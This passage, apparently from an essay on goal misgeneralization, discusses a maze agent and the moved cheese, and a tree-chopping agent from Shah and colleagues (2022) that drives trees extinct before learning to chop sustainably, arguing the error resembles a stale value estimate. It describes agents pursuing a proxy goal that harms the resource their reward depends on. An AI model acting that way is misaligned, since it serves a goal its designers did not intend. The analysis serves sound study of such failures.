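Whether the agent could have known that the cheese had moved doesn't depend on the designers' intentions. If the moved cheese is in view, an agent that had learned to look for it could have found it at once. If nothing in view has changed, even an agent with the right goal would have gone to the corner first.

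The distinction is also weaker for agents that never stop learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back. The agent learns to chop as fast as it can and drives the trees extinct. It learns only after a long time to spare the last few, so the trees and its reward recover. The paper calls the overchopping goal misgeneralization because fast chopping and sustainable chopping both fitted the agent's early experience.

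The agent's estimate for a nearly empty forest was wrong from the start, since the rules never changed and the agent could see how many trees were left. The error closely resembles a stale value because the estimate worked well while trees were plentiful and the agent later corrected it by ordinary learning. An agent that couldn't count the trees would have had a single value for chopping, which would have become outdated as the forest shrank. In a version where extinct trees never grew back, the agent still chopped down the last one, and no further learning could have restored its reward.
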